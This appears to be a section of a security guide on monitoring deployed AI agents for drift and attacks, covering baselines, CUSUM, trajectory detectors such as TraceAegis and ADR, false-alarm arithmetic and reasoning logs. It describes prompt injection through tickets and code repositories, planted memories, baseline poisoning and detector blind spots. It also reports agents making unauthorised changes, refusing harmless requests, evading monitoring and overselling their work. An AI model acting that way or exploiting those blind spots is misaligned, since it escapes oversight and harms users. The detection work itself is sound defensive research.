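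This approximation is rough when some categories are almost empty, and the exact result can be worse. In a sample of 10 calls, an unchanged support agent has a 43% chance of making no writes. The formula then includes the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so software usually replaces the zero with a small number. If that number is 0.01%, the missing writes contribute 0.53 to the index, enough to raise an alarm. If it is 1%, they contribute only 0.15. The replacement value, which few analysts check, can therefore determine whether nearly half of these samples trigger an alert.

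Scoring short-lived agents separately will cause many false alarms. Pooling 100 agents of the same type, with 10 calls each, gives 1,000 calls and should reduce the noise a good deal. The reduction will probably be smaller than the formula implies, because calls within a run depend on one another. An agent that has just searched for a document is likely to read it next, so ten calls from one run contain less information than ten calls from ten different runs.

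The baseline sample can also be too small. Rath's method compares windows of 50 interactions with a baseline of 20. If each interaction were one call in one of four categories, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.21. Rath uses measures other than PSI and requires three low scores in a row before declaring drift. This should remove some of the noise, but consecutive windows can overlap and all share the same 20-interaction baseline.

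### Catching slow change

Comparing one day with the baseline works poorly when the change is slow, because no single day is unusual enough. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. Each day, the monitoring system adds today's value to yesterday's sum and subtracts an allowance. If the result is negative, the sum resets to zero.

Suppose the support agent's tool calls normally fail 4% of the time. The team sets the allowance at 5% and the alarm level at 5 points. On four successive days, the error rate is 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%.

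- On day one the excess is 0, so the sum is 0.
- On day two the excess is 1, so the sum is 1.
- On day three the excess is 2, so the sum is 3.
- On day four the excess is 3, so the sum is 6, and the system raises an alarm.

A simple limit of 10% a day would have missed all four days. The allowance is a little above the normal rate so that ordinary days pull the sum back towards zero. It also means that an error rate that rises from 4% to 4.9% and stays there will never raise an alarm.

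CUSUM can also raise false alarms when samples are small. With 5,000 calls a day, chance moves a 4% error rate by about 0.3 points on a typical day, so an excess of 3 points is unlikely to be chance. With 50 calls a day, chance moves it by about 3 points. Six errors in 50 calls is a 12% error rate, which is enough to raise the alarm in a single day, and an unchanged agent would have a day that bad about once every ten weeks. A team with little data can reduce these false alarms by using a larger allowance or adding up its results by the week.

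### Rolling and fixed baselines

AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous, because normal behaviour changes as people use the agent more. A rolling baseline solves that problem by treating recent behaviour as normal, but it can also come to treat a harmful change as normal if the change happens slowly enough. Sharif calls it baseline poisoning when an attacker shifts the agent's behaviour a little at a time until a later attack looks ordinary.

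Suppose emails make up 2% of the support agent's calls and their share grows by half a point each week, reaching 15% after 26 weeks. With calls split into two categories, emails and everything else, a rolling baseline that compares each week with the previous four misses this drift, because the PSI never rises above about 0.005. Comparing the last week with the original 2% gives a PSI of 0.28.

AEBA requires a long-term reference as a defence against this, and treats a large gap between the short-term and long-term baselines as a warning. The draft does not specify whether the 90-day window moves forward. If it does, it would help very little, because comparing each week with the previous 13 gives a PSI of only about 0.02. The team needs a fixed reference to catch a change that takes six months.

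Even with a fixed reference, the PSI would not pass 0.25 until week 25. A CUSUM with an allowance of 3% and an alarm level of 5 points would raise an alarm in week 7, when emails were only 5.5% of calls. The allowance acts as a fixed reference as long as nobody recalculates it from recent data.

It is probably sensible to use a rolling baseline for daily alerts and keep a fixed one alongside it. The team would replace the fixed baseline only after someone has reviewed the agent's current behaviour and accepted it as normal. This review takes work, but without it, changes in behaviour become part of the baseline automatically. A fixed baseline also includes any faults the agent had when the team recorded it, so the original behaviour needs the same review.

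### Drift after an update

A change of model or prompt is the easiest cause of drift to test, because the team can run the old and new versions on the same requests. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language-model systems safely, recommends doing this after every update, with one fixed set of requests and another that reflects new conditions. It measures drift as the probability that two successive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, where an outcome might be answering, abstaining, escalating or authorising an action.

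If the support agent's new version chooses a different outcome on 40 of 500 saved tickets, drift is 8%. Someone should read those 40 decisions before judging the update, since some may be improvements. The measure misses changes within an outcome. If the agent used to refund £49 and now refunds £98, the outcome is still a refund, so no drift is recorded. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the correctness of the answers as well.

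Some of the 8% difference may have nothing to do with the update. As Rao and colleagues point out, AI systems often give different outputs for the same input. The team can estimate this variation by running the old version twice on the same tickets. If the two runs differ on 25 of the 500 tickets, or 5%, the update may account for only about three percentage points of the 8%.

An update can also happen without the company's knowledge. *The Dice Roll Method* cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found that the accuracy and style of ChatGPT's answers had changed substantially while the version name stayed the same. Running the saved tickets every week, even when nothing seems to have changed, would give the team a chance to notice such an update.

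### Drift in users' requests

An agent's behaviour can also change because its users want different things. AWS distinguishes three kinds of change and warns that confusing them leads teams to fix the wrong thing. In data drift, the inputs change, such as when the share of billing tickets rises. In concept drift, the right response to an input changes, such as when a new policy requires a manager's approval for refunds above £100. In performance drift, the agent's output gets worse.

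The team can check for data drift by recalculating the averages with the original mix of tickets. In the earlier example, the support agent's average rose from 4.2 to 6 steps per ticket. If password tickets still take three steps and billing tickets still take nine, the average for the original mix remains 4.2, and the new mix explains the whole change. If billing tickets now take twelve steps, the agent or its tools have changed as well.

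Concept drift is harder to see in the logs because the agent may behave as it did before. After the policy change, an agent that keeps issuing refunds of £150 without approval will still match its baseline. The team would have to compare its actions with the current policy instead.

### Drift from stored memory

Many agents keep notes about their users and read those notes in later runs. The notes can change an agent's behaviour even when the model, the prompt and the user's request stay the same.

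The most careful measurement is in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether preferences from a user's private life affect unrelated professional tasks. In one scenario, an agent remembers that its user likes to skim novels and then chooses a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

The researchers built 105 scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. They ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed a bias such as impatience or thrift. They measured the share of critical settings in the tool call that changed to a worse value than in the run without memories. Across eight models, neutral memories degraded between 5% and 12% of the critical settings, and biased memories between 38% and 83%.

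These are worst-case figures, because a language model repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to maximise drift in GPT-5.2. They do not estimate how often deployed agents make such mistakes. Matching words explain only part of the effect. When Dabas and colleagues replaced the memories with ones from other scenarios, which shared no terms with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 retained 41%.

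Because the agent still calls the right tool, its tool mix can stay the same while it makes a private code repository public or lowers the priority of a fraud case. A team will see the change only if its baseline includes the arguments the agent passes to its tools. Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan 6,062 real tools available through MCP servers and flagged 608, or 10%, as having settings open to this kind of influence. In a test of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, they induced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. A team could use a similar scan to decide which arguments to track.

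In the experiments, biased memories could produce almost the full effect even when they were a small fraction of the total. So although an agent's memory builds up over months, one new note might shift its behaviour abruptly. The shift would last for as long as the agent kept retrieving the note.

An attacker can use memory in the same way. In *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the autonomous agent OpenClaw, researchers planted a false policy rule in the agent's memory, and the agent kept rejecting harmless requests in later sessions. To check for either problem, a team could run its saved tickets with the agent's memory on and then off. A difference between the two runs would point to memory as the cause, but the team would still have to read the notes to learn whether an attacker had planted them.

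### Drift within one long run

Some researchers also use "drift" to mean an agent gradually moving away from its task within a single run. In an example from *Taming OpenClaw*, an agent asked to inspect a system went on to make unauthorised configuration changes and restart services improperly, until the system became inaccessible. The example shows how each step can lead to a worse one without an attacker, but not how often this happens.

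To measure drift within a task, it is better to compare step 30 of a run with step 30 of other runs on similar tasks than with the run's own first steps. An agent normally reads and searches early in a task and writes later, so its last steps will differ greatly from its first even when it is working properly. Rath's method uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline for the rest, so it risks counting ordinary progress as drift.

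In simulated workflows, Rath found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions and a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% among drifting systems. These results follow from assumptions about how agents deteriorate, so a security team can't use them to predict when a deployed agent will drift.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models stay within their authorised limits during tasks with several tool calls. The researchers ran each task four times and counted violations involving data, tools, scope and time. Each model's overall drift rate varied little between repetitions, with a standard deviation below 0.02. Tasks that produced drift at least once did so in about 83–86% of their runs. If drift occurred at random in a fifth of runs, that figure would be about 34%. This suggests that certain tasks reliably lead an agent past its limits, which is another reason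 to keep separate baselines for different task types. A team may be able to find many of these tasks by running each one a few times before deployment.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, reports a much more alarming figure in *Autonomous Agents are a Shitshow*. He cites a study of 847 agent deployments in which 89.4% of agents drifted from their goals after about 30 steps. He does not explain how the researchers defined drift, how they observed the agents or whether the deployments were live systems. He names Owen Sakawa as the first author, but the abstract of what appears to be the same paper, by Sakawa, Mwaniki and Bello, discusses the new weaknesses of agents in general terms and includes no measurement of drift.

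Both numbers also appear in Rath's paper, where 847 is the number of simulated workflows and 89.4% is the share of the stability score that agents retained under one of the proposed remedies. This could be a coincidence, and nothing establishes a connection between the two studies. Without a definition of drift and a method for measuring it, the 89.4% is not usable as an estimate of how often deployed agents drift.

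There is also little evidence that detectors of this kind of change work. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a tool for detecting when an agent departs from its intended persona. The tool scored an AUC of 0.92, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen deviant prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 92% of the time. But the researchers tested it on only 100 prompts, which they wrote themselves, and they caution that real prompts may differ.

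### Are agents easier to baseline than people?

There are two opposing views on how well baselines can work for agents. One is that agents are easier to baseline than people because their jobs are narrower. Sharif describes a hypothetical shopping agent that makes 95% of its payments through one provider, usually for around $40, and few employees are that regular. According to Sharif, agents also generate events at ten to a thousand times the human rate, so an agent could make enough calls in a day to nearly eliminate sampling noise. It would still need to run for several weeks before the team could learn its weekly and monthly patterns.

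The opposing view is that agents are too variable and too short-lived to have a useful baseline. A model can respond differently to the same request, developers keep changing the agent's prompt and tools, and many agents stop running before they have made enough calls to measure. ARMO's criticism of tight and loose baselines applies most strongly to these agents.

Variation between individual responses is probably a less serious problem for a baseline than agents' frequent changes and short lifespans, which limit the amount of comparable data. A baseline only requires a stable average, and in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, each model's overall rate was nearly constant even though individual runs could differ. However, that experiment used the same tasks each time, while a deployed agent gets new ones every day.

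The disagreement therefore seems to be largely about different kinds of agent. An agent that reconciles invoices every night with the same five tools should be easier to baseline than any accounts clerk. A coding assistant that works on whatever its user asks, with tools that change every week, may well be harder to baseline than the developer who uses it. Agents that exist for thirty seconds can only be compared with a shared baseline for their type. If one of them misbehaves while hundreds of others work normally, the group average will hardly change, so the security team will have to find the problem in that run's record.

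## Finding abnormal runs in tool calls

The obvious way to judge a single run is by its list of tool calls. For thirty years, security researchers have looked for intrusions in similar lists, although the early ones came from ordinary programs.

### Short sequences of system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) studied system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file, and a program can do little damage without them. The researchers recorded which calls normally follow which within a short window, then counted how often new runs departed from that record.

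The same method works on the support agent. Suppose that in a normal run it reads the ticket, searches for the policy, reads the policy, issues a refund and sends an email. With a lookahead window of two calls, the database of normal behaviour contains seven pairs.

| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Search | Read policy |
| Search | Read policy | Refund |
| Read policy | Refund | Email |
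| Refund | Email | (none) |

Now a ticket with hidden instructions makes the agent send a second email at the end of the run. The new run has nine pairs, and two of them are missing from the database: an email two places after a refund, and an email right after another email. The mismatch rate is 2 in 9, or 22%. A real database would combine thousands of runs, and if some of them legitimately ended with two emails, the attack would produce no mismatches.

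Forrest and colleagues tested the idea mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied messages through it, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs for a window of six calls. Between 5% and 32% of the pairs from other common programs failed to match those from sendmail. The method also detected several known intrusions involving sendmail and the printing program lpr.

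The method worked on sendmail because the program's code fixes most of the order of its calls. A language model chooses each call afresh, so an agent's database may keep growing for much longer. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, filled their database with normal behaviour from both artificial tests and live use. For an agent, live runs give a more realistic picture than test tickets, but they may already include an attack.

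The 1996 method deliberately ignored the arguments of each call, to test how much the order of calls alone could detect. This omission matters more for agents. If the hidden instruction changes only the recipient of the usual email, or turns a £49 refund into £4,900, every pair of calls still matches.

### TraceAegis and the structure of a task

A window of a few calls also shows little of how a whole task is structured. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns this structure from normal runs. It needs only the tool calls, their arguments and their results, all of which a gateway can record. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

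One of the test agents in TraceAegis directs patients to the right clinic. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may query them in either order. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels, with the symptom lookup at the top, the symptom analysis below it, and the clinics together on the level below that. Tools on the same level can be called in any order. The detector then splits the run into two units, one leading from the symptoms to orthopaedics and the other from the symptoms to psychiatry, so both orders count as the same behaviour.

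A language model next turns the units into rules. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics in normal runs, the rule lists them as conditions for an orthopaedic referral. TraceAegis first checks whether a new run's units have the expected structure. If they do, it checks whether the conditions hold. A run fails the first check if it queries a clinic before looking up the symptoms, and the second if it sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

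Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a carmaker. For each agent, they used 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and the rest followed a familiar sequence but had something wrong in the content. They compared the results with those of the same language models judging runs without TraceAegis.

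The main gain was in recall, the share of abnormal runs that raise an alert. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, recall rose from 78% to 97% on the clinic agent and from 49% to 93% on the purchasing agent. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 98% to 93% on the clinic agent and from 96% to 94% on the purchasing agent. TraceAegis caught 149 of the 150 clinic runs that had a familiar sequence but wrong content, which the 1996 method could not have caught.

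This result depended mostly on the levels. Without them, the rules became tangled and mixed several clinics together, and the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Removing the rules but keeping the levels lowered it only to 0.89.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company whose own testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. It caught 132 of 140 runs with a manipulated sequence or condition, a recall of 94%, but the test has no matching count of false alarms. In one attack, a hidden payload in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. No single step looked malicious, so a filter that examined calls one at a time would probably have passed them all.

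Both benchmark agents follow a set workflow, which is the easiest case for a method like this. New runs add relations between tools to the learned structure but never remove old ones, so a bad run that gets into the training data makes the check looser until someone rebuilds the structure.

### Trajectory Guard and the danger of averages

TraceAegis compares a run with earlier runs of the same agent. A detector could instead compare the run with the task the user assigned, which would help when the agent has little history.

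In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) started with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The simplest method, embedding every step, averaging the results and looking for runs with an unusual average, failed. The best of three standard methods reached an F1 of 0.69, because one bad step in a run of ten contributes only a tenth of the average. A normal run on an odd ticket can easily have a more unusual average than a routine run with one harmful email in it.

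Trajectory Guard takes the order of an agent's steps into account. One small neural network converts the task into a list of 128 numbers. Another, a recurrent network, processes the run and updates its own list of 128 numbers after each step. During training, the system learns to make each task's list close to that of its own run and far from those of other tasks' runs. It also learns to reconstruct the original steps from the run's list. If a run's list is far from its task's list, the agent probably followed the wrong plan. If the system reconstructs a run poorly, the run probably has an unusual step or its steps are in an unusual order.

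Matching runs to tasks and rebuilding the steps together gave an F1 of 0.92 on the validation data, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for rebuilding alone.

Advani trained the system on 5,752 normal runs and made test anomalies by asking GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone contract also searched for new apps to download. F1 was 0.88 on one data source and 0.94 on the other. The results imply that about 5% of the normal runs raised a false alarm.

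On two outside collections, Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs and 92% of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. Neither collection had any normal runs, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100% on both.

Speed is the better argument for Trajectory Guard. It takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the language models that Advani used as judges took between 557 and 892 milliseconds. The best judge was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95. A team could therefore use Trajectory Guard to check runs in progress and save the slower judge for the suspicious ones. Long runs would be a problem, though, because the 128 numbers that represent each run can hold only a limited amount of information. Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more.

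### TrajAD and the faulty step

An alert on a run of forty steps still leaves an analyst with forty steps to read. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model to name the step where the trouble began. (This is Yibing Liu, not the Jiahao Liu who worked on TraceAegis.)

Training such a model requires many faulty runs with the fault marked, and these are scarce. The researchers took successful runs from an existing collection, introduced an error into one step of each, and had a language model continue from there as if the error had happened. Because they chose the step, they didn't have to label it by hand. This produced 63,484 runs, half normal and half faulty, in fields that included programming, mathematics and web browsing. People who reviewed 500 of them agreed with the marked step 94.5% of the time.

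The faults were of three kinds. Some runs failed through bad reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others succeeded but wasted steps, for example by looping. In the rest, the agent carried on although the task was impossible or already finished. Few of these are what a SOC would call an attack, so TrajAD is better evidence about detecting malfunctioning agents than manipulated ones. TrajAD uses the agent's written reasoning as well as its tool calls.

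The trained model had 4 billion parameters, which is small enough to run cheaply. Training raised its precision from 79% to 83% and its recall from 69% to 82%. The gain was much larger for locating the fault, where accuracy rose from 5.5% to 53.8%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact step and a roughly matching description of what was wrong. The description was required because models could often guess the step number without identifying the error.

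TrajAD remained almost as good at detecting faults when tested on a new kind of task, but it became worse at locating them. Liu and colleagues trained it without any tasks in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score for detection was 83%, almost the same as with full training, while its accuracy in locating the fault dropped from 53% to 38%.

TrajAD is intended to check the run at regular intervals, stop it when it finds a fault, and return the agent to the step before the fault. This saves work when the agent is solving a puzzle, but it can't undo an email the support agent has already sent or a refund it has already issued.

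### Zavrak's test of shape against content

These detectors differ in how much of each call they use. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) is the most careful comparison of which parts help detect abnormal runs.

Zavrak represents each run as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. An edge joins two calls if they are consecutive or if text from the result of one reappears in the arguments of the other. For example, if the support agent finds an account number in the ticket and uses it in the refund request, an edge joins the two calls. After the run has finished, a classifier labels the whole graph as normal or attacked.

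Each node could carry metadata (the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments) and content (embeddings of the arguments and the response).

The main data were 605 normal and 3,797 attacked runs of 80 tasks from RAS-Eval, a public security benchmark. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker altered both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned. The measure was AUROC (reported as AUC in Nautilus Compass), the chance of ranking a random attacked run above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

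The result depended heavily on how Zavrak split the data. One split tested the classifier only on tasks absent from its training data, while the other allowed runs of the same task in both the training and test sets.

| Information used | AUROC on unseen tasks | AUROC with shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Content | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The classifier had mostly learned to recognise tasks by their tools. Metadata therefore looks almost good enough to use when the training and test runs share tasks, but on new tasks the classifier did little better than guessing. The 0.64 figure is also unstable, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 across three repetitions. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the test tasks were new to the detector.

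The graph added little. The best graph network scored 0.917 on unseen tasks, and a plain network that ignored the edges scored 0.896. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored higher than both, at 0.975. It caught 93% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7% of normal runs.

XGBoost's success with pooled embeddings seems to contradict Advani's finding that averaging hides the bad step, but the two studies differ in at least two ways. Zavrak kept each embedding dimension's maximum across the run as well as its average, so one extreme step could still show up in the pooled embedding. XGBoost also learned from thousands of labelled attacks, whereas Advani's standard methods only looked for unusual runs. Neither paper tests which difference matters more.

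Attacks that changed more were easier to find. In one test with a graph network, Zavrak caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, 82% of those that altered only responses, and just 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered only arguments. Swapping one file path or account number for another barely changes the embedding, but an attacker would use this kind of swap to redirect a refund.

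A second benchmark, ATBench, was harder, with a best AUROC of 0.78. It has 999 usable runs, typically with only two or three tool calls each. Combining the two benchmarks and adding normal runs from a third source gave an AUROC of 0.99, but Zavrak does not treat this as evidence of better detection. The third source had no attacked runs, so a classifier could do well by recognising where a run came from.

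The content scores on RAS-Eval may also be too high. All the attacks ran on one language model, while the normal runs came from eight, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that model's writing style. Zavrak found no such clue in the metadata but could not rule it out in the content. The method also needs labelled examples of attacks. A graph network's AUROC was 0.94 with all the labels but 0.80 with a tenth of them, and training it first on normal runs did not make up the difference. A tenth is still a few hundred labelled runs, which is more than many security teams will have.

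### When the shape of a run is enough

In a conference session, the monitoring vendor Datadog reported a result that seems to conflict with Zavrak's. It described 656 runs on three of Anthropic's Claude models. On well-defined tasks, the number, order and variety of tool calls were enough to spot misbehaviour with 100% precision, without access to the model's reasoning. On vague tasks, these signals were no longer reliable. About 30% of misaligned runs looked completely normal until the researchers compared their outputs with those of clean runs.

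The session's description omits how many runs misbehaved, how the researchers defined misbehaviour and what recall they achieved. The session is weaker evidence than Zavrak's paper, but the two results are compatible.

Datadog compared runs in structured workflows with a baseline of clean runs, which showed what a normal run looks like for that job. Zavrak's classifier was applied to tasks it had never encountered, with no baseline for how many searches or emails to expect. A nightly invoice agent is closer to Datadog's case, while a coding assistant that gets a different request each time is closer to Zavrak's.

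Detection also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Most of the RAS-Eval attacks changed what the agent sent or received but left its choice of tools largely unchanged. The runs that Datadog caught must have had a different pattern of tool calls, or this method would not have caught them. An agent that makes thirty extra calls is easy to find by counting, but one that makes the usual five calls and refunds the wrong customer is not.

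Precision and AUROC measure different things. A detector can reach 100% precision by raising an alert only for the most extreme runs, while missing many other abnormal runs. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks abnormal runs above normal ones.

The method fails on vague tasks because clean runs of them already vary so much. If the support agent's instruction is "sort out this customer's problem", either four or forty tool calls may be normal. The agent's owners can partly fix this by splitting a broad job into narrower ones, each with its own baseline.

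Datadog recommends comparing outputs for the 30% that look normal. Suppose the support agent makes all the right calls but tells Ms Okafor that she is not owed a refund. The team could give her ticket to a trusted version of the agent and compare the two emails. Checking a run this way roughly doubles its cost, and a person or program must decide whether differently worded emails differ in substance. It is probably practical only for a sample of runs or for important actions.

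### ADR's two stages

If most of the signal is in the content, a capable language model should be able to judge a run by reading it, but doing this for every run is expensive. ADR, the Uber system whose laptop sensor supplied the records described earlier, divides the work between two stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o screens every run with a short prompt. It looks for warning signs such as phrases typical of prompt injection, requests involving passwords or permissions, and steps that are harmless alone but risky together. Only clearly harmless runs should skip further checks.

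Everything else goes to Claude Sonnet 4, which investigates somewhat like a human analyst. It can choose to read the source code of the tools the agent used, look up known attack techniques or check the company's security policies. Source code is useful because a tool's name may be misleading. If a tool called "format report" also uploads the report to an outside server, the upload will be visible in the code but not in a list of tool calls.

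Li and colleagues compared ADR with three existing detectors, including Meta's LlamaFirewall, on 302 tasks based partly on Uber's experience. The tasks averaged 28.5 tool calls each, and 42 of the 302 were malicious.

| Detector | Attacks found, out of 42 | False alarms, out of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 |

ADR's recall was therefore 67%, and it varied a lot by type of attack. ADR found all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. An agent that misuses its legitimate access leaves few obvious signs, and UEBA has the same difficulty with employees. There were too few attacks of each type to conclude much more.

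The comparison probably favours ADR somewhat, because the same team designed the detector, the list of attack techniques and the benchmark. The rival systems came from elsewhere, and two of them used their standard thresholds. Still, the difference in false alarms is large. ADR raised none on 260 tasks, while the others raised at least 30.

The average cost was $0.024 per task, so 10,000 runs a day would cost about $240. The first stage settled 41% of the tasks at $0.017 each, and the rest cost $0.029 each. When the researchers sent every task straight to the second stage, the average rose to $0.031, so triage saved only $0.007 per task.

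Triage also missed some attacks. Removing it raised recall from 67% to 80.5% but added two false alarms. For a company with 10,000 runs a day, the extra $70 might be well worth paying. It is less clear that the extra false alarms would be acceptable, because two in 260 would mean about 77 a day.

Removing either source code or threat information from the second stage cut recall to below 60%. Removing the policy check made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that most attacks in the benchmark broke obvious security rules anyway, so policies might matter more for an agent whose limits are specific to one company.

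ADR did better on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. It found all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. A language model given the same text as the agent has a good chance of detecting an injected instruction.

At Uber, analysts judged 34% of the ADR alerts that reached them to be true and harmful. Another 17% were true but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. The remaining 49% were false alarms, largely from complicated sessions such as analysing a large codebase. Most of the true alerts involved exposed credentials, not attackers. Nobody knows how many attacks ADR missed, because finding out would require reviewing the runs that raised no alert.

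Li and colleagues argue that many of these false alarms were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, and that the benchmark was never meant to reproduce the mix of incidents at a real company. Both points are fair, but an analyst still has to read a cautious referral like any other alert. A test that produced no false alarms was a poor guide to what analysts would face.

### Few attacks among many runs

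Part of the gap comes from the size of the test. A test with 260 harmless tasks cannot show that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate were 1.15%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in all 260 tasks, since 0.9885^260 is about 0.05. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with any rate up to about 1.15%.

Apply that rate to 10,000 runs a day, roughly Uber's volume, and there are 115 false alarms. Now assume that five of those runs are malicious. With a recall of 67%, ADR would catch 3.35 of them on average. Precision would be

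3.35 / (3.35 + 115) ≈ 3%.

An analyst would read about 35 alerts for each real attack. At ten minutes per alert, the team would spend 19 hours a day on alerts. The same detector had 100% precision on the benchmark. Its precision would be lower here because of the possible false-alarm rate and because attacks are much rarer. In the benchmark, 14% of tasks were malicious, compared with 0.05% of runs in this example.

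The actual false-alarm rate could be far below 1.15%, and precision depends heavily on it. The table uses the same recall and the same five malicious runs.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 77% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 25% |
| 1.15% | 115 | 3% |
| 5.5%, as on AgentDojo | 550 | 0.6% |

For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.034%. To show this with 95% confidence, a test would need about 9,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. No study described here comes close. XGBoost's 7% rate in Zavrak's test would produce about 700 false alarms a day, and Trajectory Guard's 5% rate about 500.

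The assumption of five malicious runs matters just as much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of a collection of coding sessions, and severe overselling in 1.8%. If 1.9% of 10,000 runs were bad and a detector caught 67% of them, about half its alerts would be right even with a false-alarm rate of 1.15%. This is only an illustration, because ADR's recall for this kind of behaviour is unknown, but it suggests that a SOC looking for any serious misbehaviour has an easier problem than one looking only for attackers. The higher base rate also helps explain Uber's 34%, because exposed credentials are much more common than attacks.

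A second detector can help. Suppose it independently clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real attacks. The 115 false alarms fall to about six, three of the five attacks are still flagged, and precision rises to about a third. However, the two detectors may not be independent, because a huge, messy coding session is likely to confuse both, and sessions like that caused many of Uber's false alarms. A check based on different evidence, such as the billing system's own log, should help more than another language model reading the same text.

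### Attacks spread over several runs

Even a detector with no false alarms can miss an attack if it judges each run separately, because each run may look like ordinary work. For example, an attacker could get an agent to list some files on Monday, read a configuration file on Tuesday, summarise the credentials in it on Wednesday, and send a "report" to an outside address on Thursday.

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested detectors on attacks of this kind, using one set of diluted attacks and another rewritten so that the evidence was visible only across sessions. A detector that judged each session separately had roughly half the recall on the rewritten set. Recall also fell by about half for a language model given the complete history, even though the history fitted easily within its context window.

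A third detector kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments from past sessions and gave those to the same model. It was the only detector whose recall held up on both sets. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and used language models from one company. Azarafrooz also works for a security firm, Intrinsec AI. A short memory of suspicious fragments is worth trying, but there isn't yet enough evidence to rely on one.

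## What reasoning logs can and cannot show

Many models write out their working before they act, and some detectors, including TrajAD and Uber's ADR, read that text along with the tool calls. The text can give an investigator a stated reason for an action, which tool calls alone do not. People use "reasoning" to mean several kinds of text, and the usefulness of the stated reason depends on which kind the log contains.

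### Four kinds of text

When Ms Okafor's refund request timed out, the support agent sent it again. A log might contain any of these accounts of that step.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full working text | The model, before it acts | "Timed out. It may have gone through anyway, and then she gets £98. No tool to check. Resend." |
| Provider's summary | Usually a second model, from the full text | "The refund request timed out, so I'm trying again." |
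| Plan for the user | The model, as part of its reply | "I'll refund the duplicate charge and email Ms Okafor." |
| Later explanation | The model, when someone asks | "I sent the request again because the first one had failed." |

Only the full text shows that the agent considered a double payment and went ahead anyway. The summary is accurate but leaves out this doubt, which an analyst would most want to know about. The later explanation contains an error because nobody knew at the time whether the first request had failed.

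When a model explains an earlier step, it generates new text from whatever record of the run is available to it. It may not have access to the reasoning that produced that step, so its explanation is closer to an interpretation of the record than to a memory.

### What a customer can obtain

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can record everything the model writes. Customers of the large providers usually get less. According to their 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered summaries of their newer models' reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI and Google returned a summary if the developer requested one. Anthropic returned summaries for its Claude 4 models and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

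The providers also returned reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software sent back at the next step so the model could continue its work. A company can store this data, but its analysts can't read it. How reasoning is returned varies between models and changes with new releases, so a security team should check the terms for each model it runs.

Customers can log an agent's plans and later explanations without special access, because both are ordinary output. Most security teams can therefore expect to have summaries, plans and explanations, but not the full text of the reasoning. Uber's laptop sensor has the same limit, because the histories it reads can contain only what the provider sent to the coding tool.

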